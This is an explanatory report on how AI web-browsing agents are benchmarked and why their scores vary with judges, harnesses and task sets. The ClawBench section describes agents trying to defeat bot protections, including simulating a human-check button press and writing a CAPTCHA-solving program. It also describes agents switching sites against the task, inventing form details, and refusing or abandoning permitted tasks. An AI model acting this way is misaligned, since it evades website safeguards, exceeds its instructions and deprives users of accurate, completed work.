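The instructions for the verdict require a filter to match the requested range exactly, so Operator fails the Mercedes task. A filter for items under $25 also fails if the user asked for items under $50. For words such as "cheapest", the agent must use the site's sorting function unless the page already shows every available item. An agent can still pass with an empty list of results if it performed the right actions.

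WebJudge does not use the agent's final answer to grade a run, because agents sometimes make things up. WebVoyager's judge does use the answer, and Xue and colleagues found that this often led it to pass failed runs. But WebJudge can still count a task as complete when the agent opens the right page and then gives the user the wrong price.

With OpenAI's o4-mini as its model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of verdicts, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge using the same model. The success rates it gave agents differed from the human ones by an average of 3.8 percentage points. WebJudge scored all six agents higher than people did when it used GPT-4o, and lower when it used o4-mini.

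The 85.7% figure is probably somewhat too high. One of the failures described in WebJudge's instructions is a filter set to 2001 to 2012 when the task requires 2004 to 2012. Operator made the same mistake in the Mercedes run, so the judge had help with at least one case in its own test. Xue and colleagues also ran WebJudge with more general instructions on five other benchmarks, mostly of simulated sites. Human experts agreed with about 82% of its passes, but it passed only 47.8% of the runs they considered successful.

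Later checks have given mixed results. *StructAgent* (2026) reports that a judge built in the same way, but with a different model, agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. WebJudge scored 0.44 on one set of runs and 0.26 on another, while the paper's own judge scored 0.64 and 0.58. Results also depend on what the judge is asked to do. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent's lead over another shrank from 8.33 to 1.33 percentage points when the judge had to find proof of success in the record instead of predicting the likely outcome.

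### WebRetriever and the step from page to answer

*WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test that also measures what happens after the agent reaches the right page. It has 1,550 tasks for 800 websites in several languages. The websites include popular ones from eight sectors, such as healthcare and travel, as well as specialist ones. Agents had to start on a given website and could not use search engines.

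The tasks fall into three groups, called protocols. In Protocol I, the agent only has to reach the page that satisfies the request, for example by finding data science jobs around Boston. In Protocol II, it also receives written instructions for operating the website. In Protocol III, it has to find the page, extract the information and report it correctly, for example when asked for the prerequisites for an algorithms course in MIT's 2021–2022 catalog.

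The best agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 37.1% of the tasks in Protocol I, 45.2% in Protocol II and 21.0% in Protocol III, according to human judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28.1%, 36.3% and 16.0%. The older agents did worse, and the best of them, BrowserUse, completed 24.0% in Protocol I. Protocols I and II have 1,000 tasks each but share only 550, so their scores could differ partly because the tasks differ. Dong and colleagues therefore also varied the conditions while keeping the tasks the same.

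Adding written instructions to the Protocol I tasks raised the success rates of both leading agents by about 8 percentage points. This gain is modest, given that a model wrote each task's instructions from a successful run of that task, which people had checked and improved. Even with these instructions, the agents failed on at least half of the tasks.

On the Protocol III tasks, Gemini reached the right page 43% of the time but reported the correct information only 21% of the time. For Claude, the figures were 34% and 16%. A test that counts reaching the page as success can therefore give an agent about twice the score it would get for answering the user's question. Protocol III has only 100 tasks, however, and the difference may be smaller on everyday requests because its designers deliberately chose less popular sources and put obstacles in the agent's way.

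WebRetriever also has a new automatic judge, NavEval, which reads the requests that the browser sends to the website. When an agent applies a price filter, for example, the request may contain the exact values even if no screenshot shows them clearly. NavEval agreed with people on 91.2% of runs, compared with 81.0% for WebJudge using the same model. With o4-mini, WebJudge's agreement was 75.1%, down from 85.7% on Online-Mind2Web.

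NavEval needs a record of the browser's network traffic, which outside testers may be unable to get when a product runs in its maker's cloud. Xue and colleagues, for instance, had to collect Operator's screenshots and actions from its web page. Dong and colleagues tested research agents and 2025 models rather than finished consumer products, so their results are better evidence of where agents fail than of how often today's products fail.

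### CAP and requests that span several websites

People often use several websites to make one decision. Someone buying a laptop might compare specifications at Best Buy, check stock at Target and watch reviews on YouTube. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 420 such tasks on 108 websites. The average task involves three websites, seven complex actions (such as choosing a date range or moving a map) and four items the agent has to interpret visually (such as a chart).

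An agent cataloged what each website could do, and a language model combined these functions into tasks. Human reviewers then rejected contrived tasks and tried out the rest on the live sites. One of the longest tasks is to gather material for a science fiction script. The agent being tested has to find five films on IMDb, their reviews on Letterboxd, related novels on Goodreads, research papers on Semantic Scholar and analysis videos on YouTube, all subject to minimum ratings or other conditions.

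A language model writes a checklist for each task. An automatic judge compares the agent's answer with the checklist and opens the web pages the answer cites. A task counts as a success only if the answer satisfies every item. An answer that satisfies only some items can get partial credit, but missing an essential item can cancel the credit for a whole part of the task. The judge doesn't observe the agent's browsing, so it infers from the answer whether the agent performed an action.

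In November and December 2025, Xu and colleagues tested five consumer products on 198 of the tasks, using the products' normal interfaces and default settings. For comparison, twelve computer science graduate students had an hour for each task.

| Product or group | Full success | Partial completion | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manus | 8% | 23% | 5.3 minutes |
| Fellou | 7% | 24% | 22.1 minutes |
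| Comet | 6% | 48% | 6.5 minutes |
| Genspark | 5% | 16% | 1.7 minutes |
| Dia | 4% | 19% | 1.1 minutes |
| Students | 10% | 35% | 16.3 minutes |

The 8% success rate is low, but the students managed only 10%, a difference within the variation between repeated runs. The students usually failed because they missed one of many requirements, not because they couldn't operate the websites. Partial completion is the more useful measure here, since a user might be quite happy with an answer that leaves out one video's view count. On that measure, Comet did better than the students and about twice as well as any other product. Its answers were also far longer than those of the other products, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it did much of the intermediate work correctly but didn't produce a final answer that met every requirement.

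The products had particular trouble reading charts and setting precise controls. Their average score was zero for reading values from charts and 0.11 out of 1 for selecting a range of dates. Google Flights was one of the two hardest websites, with an average score of 0.048. Selecting dates and searching for flights are central to booking travel, one of the tasks companies promote these products for.

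The automatic judge agreed with a human grader on 96 of 100 answers and passed the other four, which the grader rejected. It passed only 17 answers, so nearly a quarter of its passes were wrong, which is a large share when every product's success rate is below 10%. Xu and colleagues rescored three systems (Comet, the students and a BrowserUse agent) with five different models as the judge, and the ranking stayed the same. Several of the researchers worked or interned at FellouAI, which makes Fellou, the product that came second on both measures.

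Newer models have also struggled with long tasks. *Odysseys* (2026) takes its tasks from people's real browsing and reports that the best models completed about 44.5% of them perfectly. Giving the models more steps helped only up to a point. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tested agents on gathering information from the web and then organizing and displaying it. Most of the systems, which included ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, almost never succeeded fully. The finished AI browsers had a clear advantage on complicated pages and pop-up advertisements, so tests of a model in a research harness may underestimate how well a consumer product browses.

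CAP leaves out purchases, sending emails and anything that requires private account data. Xu and colleagues also started with 139 popular websites and removed 31 (22%) because they blocked automated visitors or required a login. An agent blocked by a shop has failed its user, but such failures hardly count in CAP, WebVoyager or Online-Mind2Web because all three are meant to exclude the sites where they are most likely.

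## The scores companies report for their own agents

When companies launch an agent or a model, they often run one of these live-site tests themselves and announce the result. For a new product, that may be the only score available. But the company chooses which tasks to leave out, which harness to use, how long the model may reason and who judges the runs. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the difference between two competing products.

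### What companies have reported

The table lists browsing scores that companies have reported. All are for Online-Mind2Web except Operator's, which is for the older WebVoyager. The scores for ChatGPT Atlas and GPT-5.4 come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4. The score for Browser Use Cloud, a paid service from the company behind the BrowserUse agent, comes from Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*. The scores for Navigator, an agent that Yutori sells to developers, come from the company's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) and *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026).

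| Agent | Reported score | Judge | Harness | Runs published |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Operator | 87% (WebVoyager) | Not stated | OpenAI's remote browser | Not stated |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | 70.9% | Not stated | The finished product | No |
| Navigator n1 | 78.7% | People, through the company Halluminate | Yutori's cloud browser, using screenshots | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | Not stated | Research setup, using screenshots | No |
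| Browser Use Cloud | 97% | The company's own automatic judge | Cloud browser plus code | Yes |
| Navigator n1.5 | 94.5%, later 97.3% | Yutori, later outside reviewers | Screenshots plus code | Not stated |

None of the companies says how many attempts its agent had at each task. Browser Use published one result per task, which may not always be from the first attempt.

Operator and Atlas were the only finished consumer products in the table, and OpenAI has withdrawn both. The other rows describe models or services for developers, so the table has no score for any consumer product on sale in December 2026.

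The figures from the newest launches don't measure how often an agent completes errands on ordinary websites. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions Mind2Web only to report that the model and an improved harness finish its tasks 1.9 times faster than the previous combination. It also reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) relays a gain of 5.2 points on a test of professional workflows. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) promotes its model mainly for coding, finance and the sciences.

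### How the judge changes the score

Yutori published two scores for Navigator n1: 78.7% from human judges and 64.7% from WebJudge, the automatic judge developed for Online-Mind2Web. The human judges came from Halluminate, which also helped Yutori build its own benchmark. Yutori also listed both kinds of score for four other agents.

| Agent | Judged by people | Judged by WebJudge | Difference in points |
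|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Navigator n1 | 78.7% | 64.7% | −14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% | −11.7 |
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | −3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.0% | 47.7% | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% | +4.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks last in the human scores and second in the WebJudge scores, and Navigator's lead over it shrinks from 23.7 points to 5.4. Yutori took the human scores for both Claude models from a post by Google but calculated their WebJudge scores from its own runs. The two columns therefore describe different runs of Claude, and the harness may have mattered as much as the judge, so the scores don't show that WebJudge scores Navigator too low and Claude too high.

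A third comparison suggests that 55.0% was too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yutori had people compare the results of different models in Scouts, its product for monitoring the web. They preferred Navigator's results to Gemini 2.5's in 79.4% of cases, but to Claude Sonnet 4.5's in only 53.4%. Yutori concluded that earlier evaluations had probably underrated Claude.

Browser Use's judge compares the agent's final answer with the task, whereas the OSU NLP Group's rules withhold that answer from WebJudge. Müller argues that this comparison has become necessary because agents now write code and extract thousands of items at once. Screenshots don't show much of that work, so a judge that relies on them may treat correct results as invented.

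The objection is reasonable, but a judge that relies on the agent's answer is more easily misled by invented details. According to the instructions in Browser Use's repository for *Online Mind2Web*, the judge should accept specific details only if the record of actions shows that the agent reached their source. Yet the documented format of the result files has no field for those actions, only for the task, the final answer, the verdict, the judge's reasoning and some technical data. The instructions also allow "not found" as a correct answer after a thorough search, and it is hard to tell from the answer alone whether a search was thorough.

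### Harnesses, attempts and copied figures

OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 with screenshots alone, so it had to find and click each control as a person would. Browser Use Cloud and Navigator n1.5 can also run code that reads or changes a page directly. Müller considers this ability the biggest improvement to his company's agent. In demonstrations by Yutori, using code cut the time to fill in a multi-page form from two minutes to one. It also cut the steps needed to collect information from a crowded page from 22 to 5. A high score for an agent that can run code is therefore weak evidence about a consumer product that only clicks and types.

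The 22-point gap between Atlas and GPT-5.4 likewise comes from comparing a finished browser with a research setup. OpenAI generally tested GPT-5.4 at the highest reasoning setting, and it warns that results in its research environment may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT. It doesn't report how GPT-5.4 would have scored inside Atlas, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gap is due to the better model.

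Developers can also adapt a harness to a test. Browser Use ran several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in sessions of 20 rounds. In each round, they changed the harness, ran it on tasks and studied the failures. Müller acknowledges that this process tends to produce tricks that work only on particular tasks. He rejected such changes by hand, kept some tasks hidden from the process and checked the agent on older datasets. He describes the gain on Online-Mind2Web as a side effect of other work, but he doesn't say whether its 300 tasks were among the hidden ones.

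The number of attempts could matter just as much. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and a task counts as complete when any of *k* independent attempts succeeds, the expected score is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each attempt succeeded independently at Atlas's rate of 70.9%, an agent allowed three attempts would complete 97.5% of tasks. The real gain would be smaller, because an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. OpenAI quotes a customer who reported that GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95% of first attempts on property tax and homeowners' association websites, and on 100% within three attempts. There is no evidence that any company in the table counted repeated attempts this way.

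Google DeepMind's results for Project Mariner on WebVoyager show a similar effect. The agent scored 83.5% normally and 90.5% with tree search, in which it explores several possible sequences of actions. An agent can safely repeat a flight search, but trying several ways of paying for the flight could charge the user more than once.

Websites that collect company scores can introduce further errors. Steel.dev's *Online Mind2Web* page lists the agents ABP and TinyFish at 90.5% and 90%. Müller's table lists them at 86% and 81%, even though both developers published their runs. Steel.dev also says Yutori measured the 55.0% score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under identical settings, but Yutori had copied the figure from Google.

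### Princeton's results and the gap to company scores

Princeton University's leaderboard for *Online Mind2Web*, part of a project called HAL, shows much lower scores. The best entry, GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness, completed 42.33% of the tasks, and the next best, with Claude Sonnet 4, completed 40.00%. Princeton's team reproduced the results and published recordings of the runs. The leaderboard is paused and its newest model is from August 2025, so readers can't use it to check any score for a 2026 model.

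It is more useful for estimating the effect of the harness. Ten combinations of a model and a reasoning setting appear twice, once with SeeAct and once with BrowserUse. The two scores differ by 2.3 to 13.3 percentage points, typically by about 10. GPT-5 scored 42.33% in one harness and 32.00% in the other. Each entry is based on a single pass through the tasks, so chance accounts for some of the difference.

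Claude Sonnet 4's results give an idea of how much the harness and the judge together can affect a score. The model scored 61.0% in the human-judged result from Google, 47.7% in Yutori's runs with WebJudge, and at most 40.00% on Princeton's leaderboard. That is a 21-point range for the same model on nominally the same tasks, though OSU may have replaced some of them between the tests.

GPT-5.4's reported score is about 50 points higher than Princeton's best. If the harness and the judge account for about as much of that gap as they do for Claude Sonnet 4, the newer model and choices that OpenAI hasn't disclosed account for the remaining 30 points or so. This estimate is rough, and a better one would require OpenAI to name its judge or someone to run GPT-5.4 in SeeAct.

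### Testing Operator again

Operator allows a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI and an outside team tested the same product on versions of the same benchmark. OpenAI reported 87%, while Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6%. An older model can't explain the 18.4-point drop, because the outside test came later.

The outside team set fixed rules where companies had made up their own. A person could step in only to get past a CAPTCHA. Testers could repeat a run if a website was down or blocked the agent, but not if the agent made a mistake or crashed. Two researchers judged each run against written criteria and agreed on 95.9% of the runs. Of the 11 earlier WebVoyager results that Akkil and colleagues collected, only three included the country where the agent ran, which can affect a site's language and layout, and only three included an explanation of how the testers counted CAPTCHAs. The judging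 method for OpenAI's result is unknown, as is the number of tasks the company removed.

A rough calculation puts an upper limit on how much of the drop the new tasks can explain. If Operator passed all of the original tasks that Akkil and colleagues considered too easy (about 15% of the set), it passed about 85% of the rest. About 10% of the revised tasks need deeper reasoning, more steps or information that changes. If Operator failed all of these and passed 85% of the others, it would have scored about 76%.

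The new tasks would therefore explain at most about 11 of the 18 points. The other 7 or 8 would have to come from the stricter rules, the judging, the changed wording or the tasks that OpenAI left out. The rules on CAPTCHAs and outages can't be the cause, because they helped the agent. A more likely cause is the rule against finding the answer on a different website.

### Why company scores are still useful

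Some companies publish enough detail for others to check their work. Browser Use kept all 300 tasks, and its agent passed 291. The company listed the nine failures. It considers two of them impossible for a browsing agent (making a meme with a frog and solving a chess puzzle), but counted both as failures in its 97% score. The other seven include ordinary errands, such as finding an Airbnb in Cleveland for three nights and using a calculator to estimate retirement savings.

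Yutori's own evaluation of Navigator n1.5 gave 94.5%. Yutori then let the OSU NLP Group and the data company Careerflow review the result, and they raised it to 97.3%, so the company had been stricter than the outside reviewers. According to Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, several trained reviewers judge each recording, and a full review costs $3,500, part of which goes to the OSU researchers. Because the company being reviewed supplies the recordings, Careerflow can confirm that the recorded runs succeeded, but not that they were the agent's first attempts.

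These reviewed scores have risen sharply since 2025. In early 2025, the best human-judged score on Online-Mind2Web was Operator's 61.3%. By mid-2026, Navigator n1.5 had reached 97.3%, and Careerflow lists another agent, Hark Handoff, at 97.67%. The steep drop in scores on longer tasks has also nearly disappeared on this test. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use completed 55.4% of the hard tasks, Navigator n1 71.1% and Navigator n1.5 96.1%.

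Comparisons within a single company's test also show progress, and they avoid some of the differences in harnesses and judges. The makers of Stagehand, a kit for building browsing agents, published a ranking of models on computer-use tasks in June 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 59.5% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.6%. Browser Use found in its own test that Claude Fable 5 was better at keeping track of a user's conditions and moving between sources, but cost far more than any other model.

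Yutori's Navi-Bench v2 tests agents on consumer tasks such as finding a flight or checking whether OpenTable has a table, and scripts check whether the agent reached the right result. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.5%, GPT-5.5 75.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 83.5%. Yutori's own Navigator n1.5 came first with 88.0%, but Yutori had trained the original Navigator on a larger collection of tasks with the same kind of check, which may have given its successor an advantage. GPT-5.4 scored 68.0%, about 25 points below the score of over 90% that OpenAI had reported for it on Online-Mind2Web, another set of everyday tasks.

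Browser Use has also moved to a harder test, and has published results that don't favor its own product. *Browser Agent Benchmark* (Yue, 2026) describes a version with 180 long tasks on live websites, each scored from 0 to 100. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol led with an average of 79.6, while the company's own agent scored 72.9. These scores are lower than those on Online-Mind2Web even though partial credit makes points easier to earn, which suggests that the tasks are considerably harder. In a later ranking on Browser Use's *Benchmarks* page, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 81.3 and GPT-6 Astra scored 77.9, though Astra cost more than five times as much. The same page ranks shopping agents on 500 online stores and puts Browser Use Cloud first with 91.8%. Two of the rival scores are marked "self-graded", and a note below the ranking reads "Graders differ."

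## Tests of purchases, bookings and applications on live websites

WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and CAP leave out the order, booking or application itself, which is the step that matters most to someone who wants an errand done. If eight models each attempted 153 such tasks on live websites, restaurants would hold tables that no one would use, and employers would read applications from a fictitious person.

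In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did that many runs and avoided most of these consequences. Their agents worked on 144 live websites, and software blocked the one message that would have made each order or booking real.

### How ClawBench blocks the final request

When someone presses a button such as "Place order", the browser sends the website's server a request containing the details. The shop has no order until that request arrives, so software that stops the request inside the browser also stops the order. ClawBench uses this in four steps:

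1. A person completes the task on the live site while software records the session.
2. The person identifies the request that would commit the task. For a meeting poll on the scheduling site Doodle, it goes to a particular address at api.doodle.com and contains four 60-minute time options. The testers note the address, the type of request and the fields it must contain.
3. An agent attempts the same task in a fresh browser. Pages load and searches run as usual, but the software compares every outgoing request with the one the testers noted. If it finds a match, it saves the contents and blocks the request.
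4. An automatic judge compares the agent's run with the person's and passes or fails it. The judge has the video, the screenshots, the network traffic, the agent's messages and actions, and the contents of any blocked request. The agent may take a different route if it ends up with equivalent details.

Participants suggested tasks based on websites they regularly use. One task is to order a Pad Thai on Uber Eats with the note "no peanuts", and another is to get car insurance quotes from at least three companies. The agent acts for a fictional user, Alex Green, who has an address, a date of birth, a résumé, a working email account and a credit card that doesn't work. Each run ends after 30 minutes, or sooner if the agent does nothing for five minutes.

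### What the method cannot make safe

The software blocks only the request it is set to catch, so all other requests reach the website. In one Doodle run, for example, the agent created an account before it submitted the poll. Zhang and colleagues examined 177,687 other requests of the kinds that can change data on a server. Nearly all were advertising trackers or background traffic. Another 464 contained words such as "submit" or "payment", but a manual check found none that carried out an irreversible part of a task.

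The block also fails if the agent switches to another site. A rule that catches rental applications on Zillow does not apply on other rental sites, and in one run the agent replaced a Zillow application with a contact message on viewit.ca.

Some tasks may have no working block. NAIL Group's documentation for *ClawBench* describes the software catching the Uber Eats order, but the address it is set to block for that task is a placeholder that deliberately matches nothing. Presumably, the non-working card prevents a real order.

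Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that they couldn't control by blocking a single request, such as those with several irreversible steps. They also excluded paid subscriptions, payments they couldn't safely block, and websites that require a code sent to a phone or a government ID. Because the final request is blocked before it reaches the website, the test can't show whether the shop would have accepted the order or the bank would have approved the payment.

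### Results for eight models

The table shows the share of tasks the judge passed, the average price of using the model and the median time per run. The cost per completed task is calculated from the first two figures and includes the money spent on failed runs.

| Model | Success rate | Cost per task | Cost per completed task | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 | $22.50 | 9.9 minutes |
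| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 | $3.90 | 10.4 minutes |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 | $2.60 | 28.9 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 | $8.20 | 12.0 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 | $9.20 | 9.6 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 | $34.10 | 15.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 | $29.20 | 3.3 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 | $3.40 | 7.6 minutes |

The people who recorded the reference runs took a median of 4.4 minutes. Of the 153 tasks, 68 were not completed by any of the eight models, and none were completed by all of them. The top score has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the order of the top three models isn't certain.

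Consumers usually pay a monthly fee rather than a price per task, but the cost of running these tasks may help explain why companies limit use. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's average cost per task, a developer would pay about $67 for 20 tasks, the daily limit on Google's Pro plan.

Results varied widely by category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 44.2% of the daily-life tasks, 23.1% of the travel tasks and 19.0% of the work tasks. GLM-5 was the best model on work tasks, at 38.1%, but completed no travel tasks. Some categories are very small, and Claude's 50.0% in finance was three of six tasks. In a finer breakdown for six of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 10 of 16 shopping tasks but none of the eight job-search tasks. The other five models together completed one job-search task.

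GPT-5.4's score is far below the 92.8% that OpenAI reported for it on Online-Mind2Web. The scoring may partly explain the gap. Human reviewers checked all the runs by two of the models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 they agreed with the judge 93.46% of the time. The judge is also Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it passed slightly fewer of that model's runs than the reviewers did, so it showed no sign of favoritism.

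The judge and the reviewers agreed on 84.97% of GPT-5.4's runs, but they did not agree on a single success. The judge passed 10 runs and the reviewers passed 13 different ones, which accounts for all 23 disagreements. The judge's score is still good evidence that GPT-5.4 rarely succeeded in this test, but it does not show which tasks the model can do.

An agent can also pass without sending the final request. Across all eight models, the judge passed about 215 runs, but the software caught a matching request in only 111. The judge therefore based at least 104 passes, nearly half, on other evidence in the record. Its instructions allow this in some cases, such as when an agent has done everything correctly up to a phone verification step.

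Published rankings add little about newer models. Steel.dev's *ClawBench* (2026), last updated on April 16, has mostly the same models, and the only addition it lists is Kimi K2.5 at 0.7%. It has no scores for the Claude Fable or GPT-6 models. Today's best models would probably complete more than a third of the tasks, because scores on other browsing tests have risen so much, but how many more is unknown.

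### A second task set that checks what the agent sent

NAIL Group has since released a second set of 130 tasks with a different scoring system. The first stage checks whether the agent sent the right type of request to the right web address. In the second stage, a language model checks whether the contents of that request fulfill the user's instruction. An order with the wrong delivery address would pass the first stage but fail the second.

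TIGER-Lab's official *ClawBench* ranking had one entry for this set in May 2026. The agent sent a matching request in 63 of 130 tasks (48.46%), but the contents were correct in only 24 (18.46%). In the other 39 tasks where it sent a matching request, a user might have received the wrong goods or sent an employer the wrong details, which can be worse than the agent giving up.

The real number of wrong orders may be lower. Some websites send a preliminary version of the final request while the user is still filling in the form, and the software may catch that version before the agent has finished. A final request may also contain only the cart's identification number, not the items in the cart.

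It is also unclear which agent produced the result. NAIL Group attributes nearly identical figures to the model GLM-5.1 in a harness called Hermes, while TIGER-Lab attributes them to a model labeled "openrouter-owl-alpha" in OpenClaw, the harness from the first test. TIGER-Lab also ranks agents by the first stage and uses the second only to break ties, so an agent that submits many wrong orders could rank above one that submits fewer, correct orders.

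### Why the agents failed

Zhang and colleagues read a sample of 26 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and labeled each with one or more causes.

| Cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---:|
| Blocked by bot defenses | 8 |
| Stopped before the final submission | 7 |
| Stuck at sign-in or sign-up | 5 |
| Chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Lost in a loop on a changing page | 3 |
| Invented details for a form | 2 |

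Bot defenses blocked agents on Instacart, Zillow, Indeed and ZipRecruiter, among others. Websites can recognize automated visitors partly by how they type and move the mouse. The people in the study left 191 to 271 milliseconds between keystrokes, while the agents left 3 to 16 and clicked without moving the mouse. Each run started in a browser with no cookies or history, which may have made the agent look more suspicious. An extension in the user's own browser has the user's cookies and history, so it might get past some of these defenses more often.

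Agents rarely benefited from recognizing what was blocking them. On Zillow, GLM-5 met a button that visitors must press and hold to show they are human. It correctly identified the button as bot protection, tried several ways to simulate the press, and then switched to another rental site, although the task specified Zillow. On Overleaf, a site for writing documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent part of its time writing a program to solve a CAPTCHA.

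The scoring rules encourage such attempts, because agents should try to solve any CAPTCHA they meet under the judge's instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the project's ethics statement, under which nobody should use the benchmark to get around bot defenses. A consumer product can ask its user to solve the CAPTCHA, which might take a few seconds. Some of these failures would then be brief interruptions for a user who is at the computer.

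Agents also wasted many actions repeating steps that didn't work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls (instructions to the browser, such as clicking or reading the page) in successful runs and 120 in failed runs that got started. On Airbnb, it performed 1,204 actions before time ran out.

Three models responded differently to problems with the same Doodle poll. Qwen 3.5 switched to the month view because clicking through the calendar week by week would take too long, and it finished in about four and a half minutes. GPT-5.4 couldn't select times in the calendar, tried about a dozen workarounds with code and gave up. Gemini 3 Flash sent an invalid command and then repeated it with small changes to the button's name, receiving the same error in 125 of its 163 turns.

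GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 runs itself, and in at least half of them it didn't send a single request to a website. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went idle in 131 runs. GLM-5, by contrast, reached the 30-minute limit in 69 runs, so it might have completed more tasks with more time.

Some early exits were probably refusals. Zhang and colleagues report that agents refused harmless tasks with real effects, such as applications, because of their safety policies. The prompt may have contributed, since it contains passwords, financial details and full permission for "security-sensitive" actions, which a cautious model could treat as signs of misuse. Refusing is also sometimes defensible. In a task that involves posting a review, for example, the agent may have to invent opinions that the prompt attributes to the user.

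A few of the judge's verdicts are doubtful. One task was to order a Big Mac and a 20-piece McNuggets on DoorDash, and Claude put those items in the cart. The judge counted the McNuggets as the wrong product because the person in the reference run had ordered two boxes of 10. The run would have failed anyway, because Claude never completed the checkout. The judge passed another run in which Claude invented a phone number for the charity Make-A-Wish.

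### When stopping before the final button is a failure

Six of the eight models had many failures in which the agent reached the last confirmation step but didn't submit. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to hesitation, but their main example doesn't show hesitation. In that example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to buy a cleanser and a serum from Soko Glam, a skincare shop. It added both to the cart and was typing the delivery address when the run ended, after 173 seconds.

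The blocking software probably cut this run short. It ends a run once it finds a matching request, and it had already accepted a preliminary request that the checkout page sent with the address still blank. The run stopped too early for either time limit, and an agent is unlikely to give up in the middle of typing a street name. Other early stops look more like the agent's own doing. On AutoTrader, for example, Claude left a listing form unfinished.

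The test prompt tells the agent not to ask for confirmation and that the user has approved every action, so an agent that chooses to stop is disobeying its instructions. Real users rarely give such broad permission, and many consumer products include a confirmation step for purchases.

A pause before payment is more useful when the user has left choices to the agent. The Soko Glam task didn't name the products, so the agent chose a $21 cleanser and a $25 serum, and most people would want to see those before paying. Someone who has named the exact product, size and price limit gains less from being asked again. In both cases, the agent has to make clear that it hasn't placed the order yet.

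Under ClawBench's pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that prepares a correct order and asks for approval fails, just like one that never opens the shop's website. A separate score for orders that are correct and ready to submit would give consumers more information, because many products are supposed to stop at that point.

### How much the shared harness explains

ClawBench ran all eight models in the same harness, OpenClaw, with the same prompt and browser actions. This makes the comparison fairer, but the ranking may depend on the harness. On Princeton's leaderboard, changing the harness typically moved a model's score on Online-Mind2Web by about 10 percentage points, and a shift of that size could reorder most of ClawBench's table.

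An effect of that size wouldn't explain GPT-5.4's low score, but a harness can have a larger effect if it leads a model to quit before opening a page. GPT-5.4 averaged only 13 tool calls per task, compared with 42 for Qwen 3.5. Its result may reflect how it reacted to this prompt and harness more than how well it can operate a website. Separating the two requires running the same model in several harnesses, which NAIL Group's related project, HarnessBench, is designed to do.

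ClawBench now supports other harnesses, including one that combines Anthropic's coding agent with the Claude in Chrome extension. Results from that setup would be closer to a consumer's experience than any in the table, although it runs the extension in Microsoft Edge through special software.

### How websites recognize and turn away agents

A website can block an agent even if the agent makes no mistakes. The mildest method is robots.txt, a public file that lists which automated visitors should stay away and which pages they should avoid. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon first listed the crawler that gathers training data for ChatGPT and later added the one that fetches live information for ChatGPT users. eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file isn't legally binding and bots can ignore it. It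 also works only for visitors with their own name, which an agent that clicks inside the user's browser may not have.

Browsers normally send their name in the user-agent string, a line of text included with each request. An agent could use this line to identify itself, and the website could then block it or treat it differently. But any program can copy the line that Chrome sends, so this method works only if the agent's developers choose to identify it honestly.

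Signed requests are harder to fake. The company behind the agent signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows which company's agent sent the request, but not whether the user approved a purchase, and the website can still refuse the visit. Signing is simplest for a cloud browser, because the secret key can stay on the company's servers. A browser on the user's computer would have to store a key where others might copy it, or get each signature from the company.

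An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, which is a drawback for its maker. Shops have commercial reasons to block agents. eMarketer describes Amazon as concerned about its advertising revenue, and in experiments by Allouah and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose a product.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

The best-known conflict over whether agents should identify themselves to websites concerns Perplexity's Comet. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block the agent. In a letter sent on October 31, 2025, a lawyer for Amazon accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and demanded that it stop covertly entering the store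 (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025).

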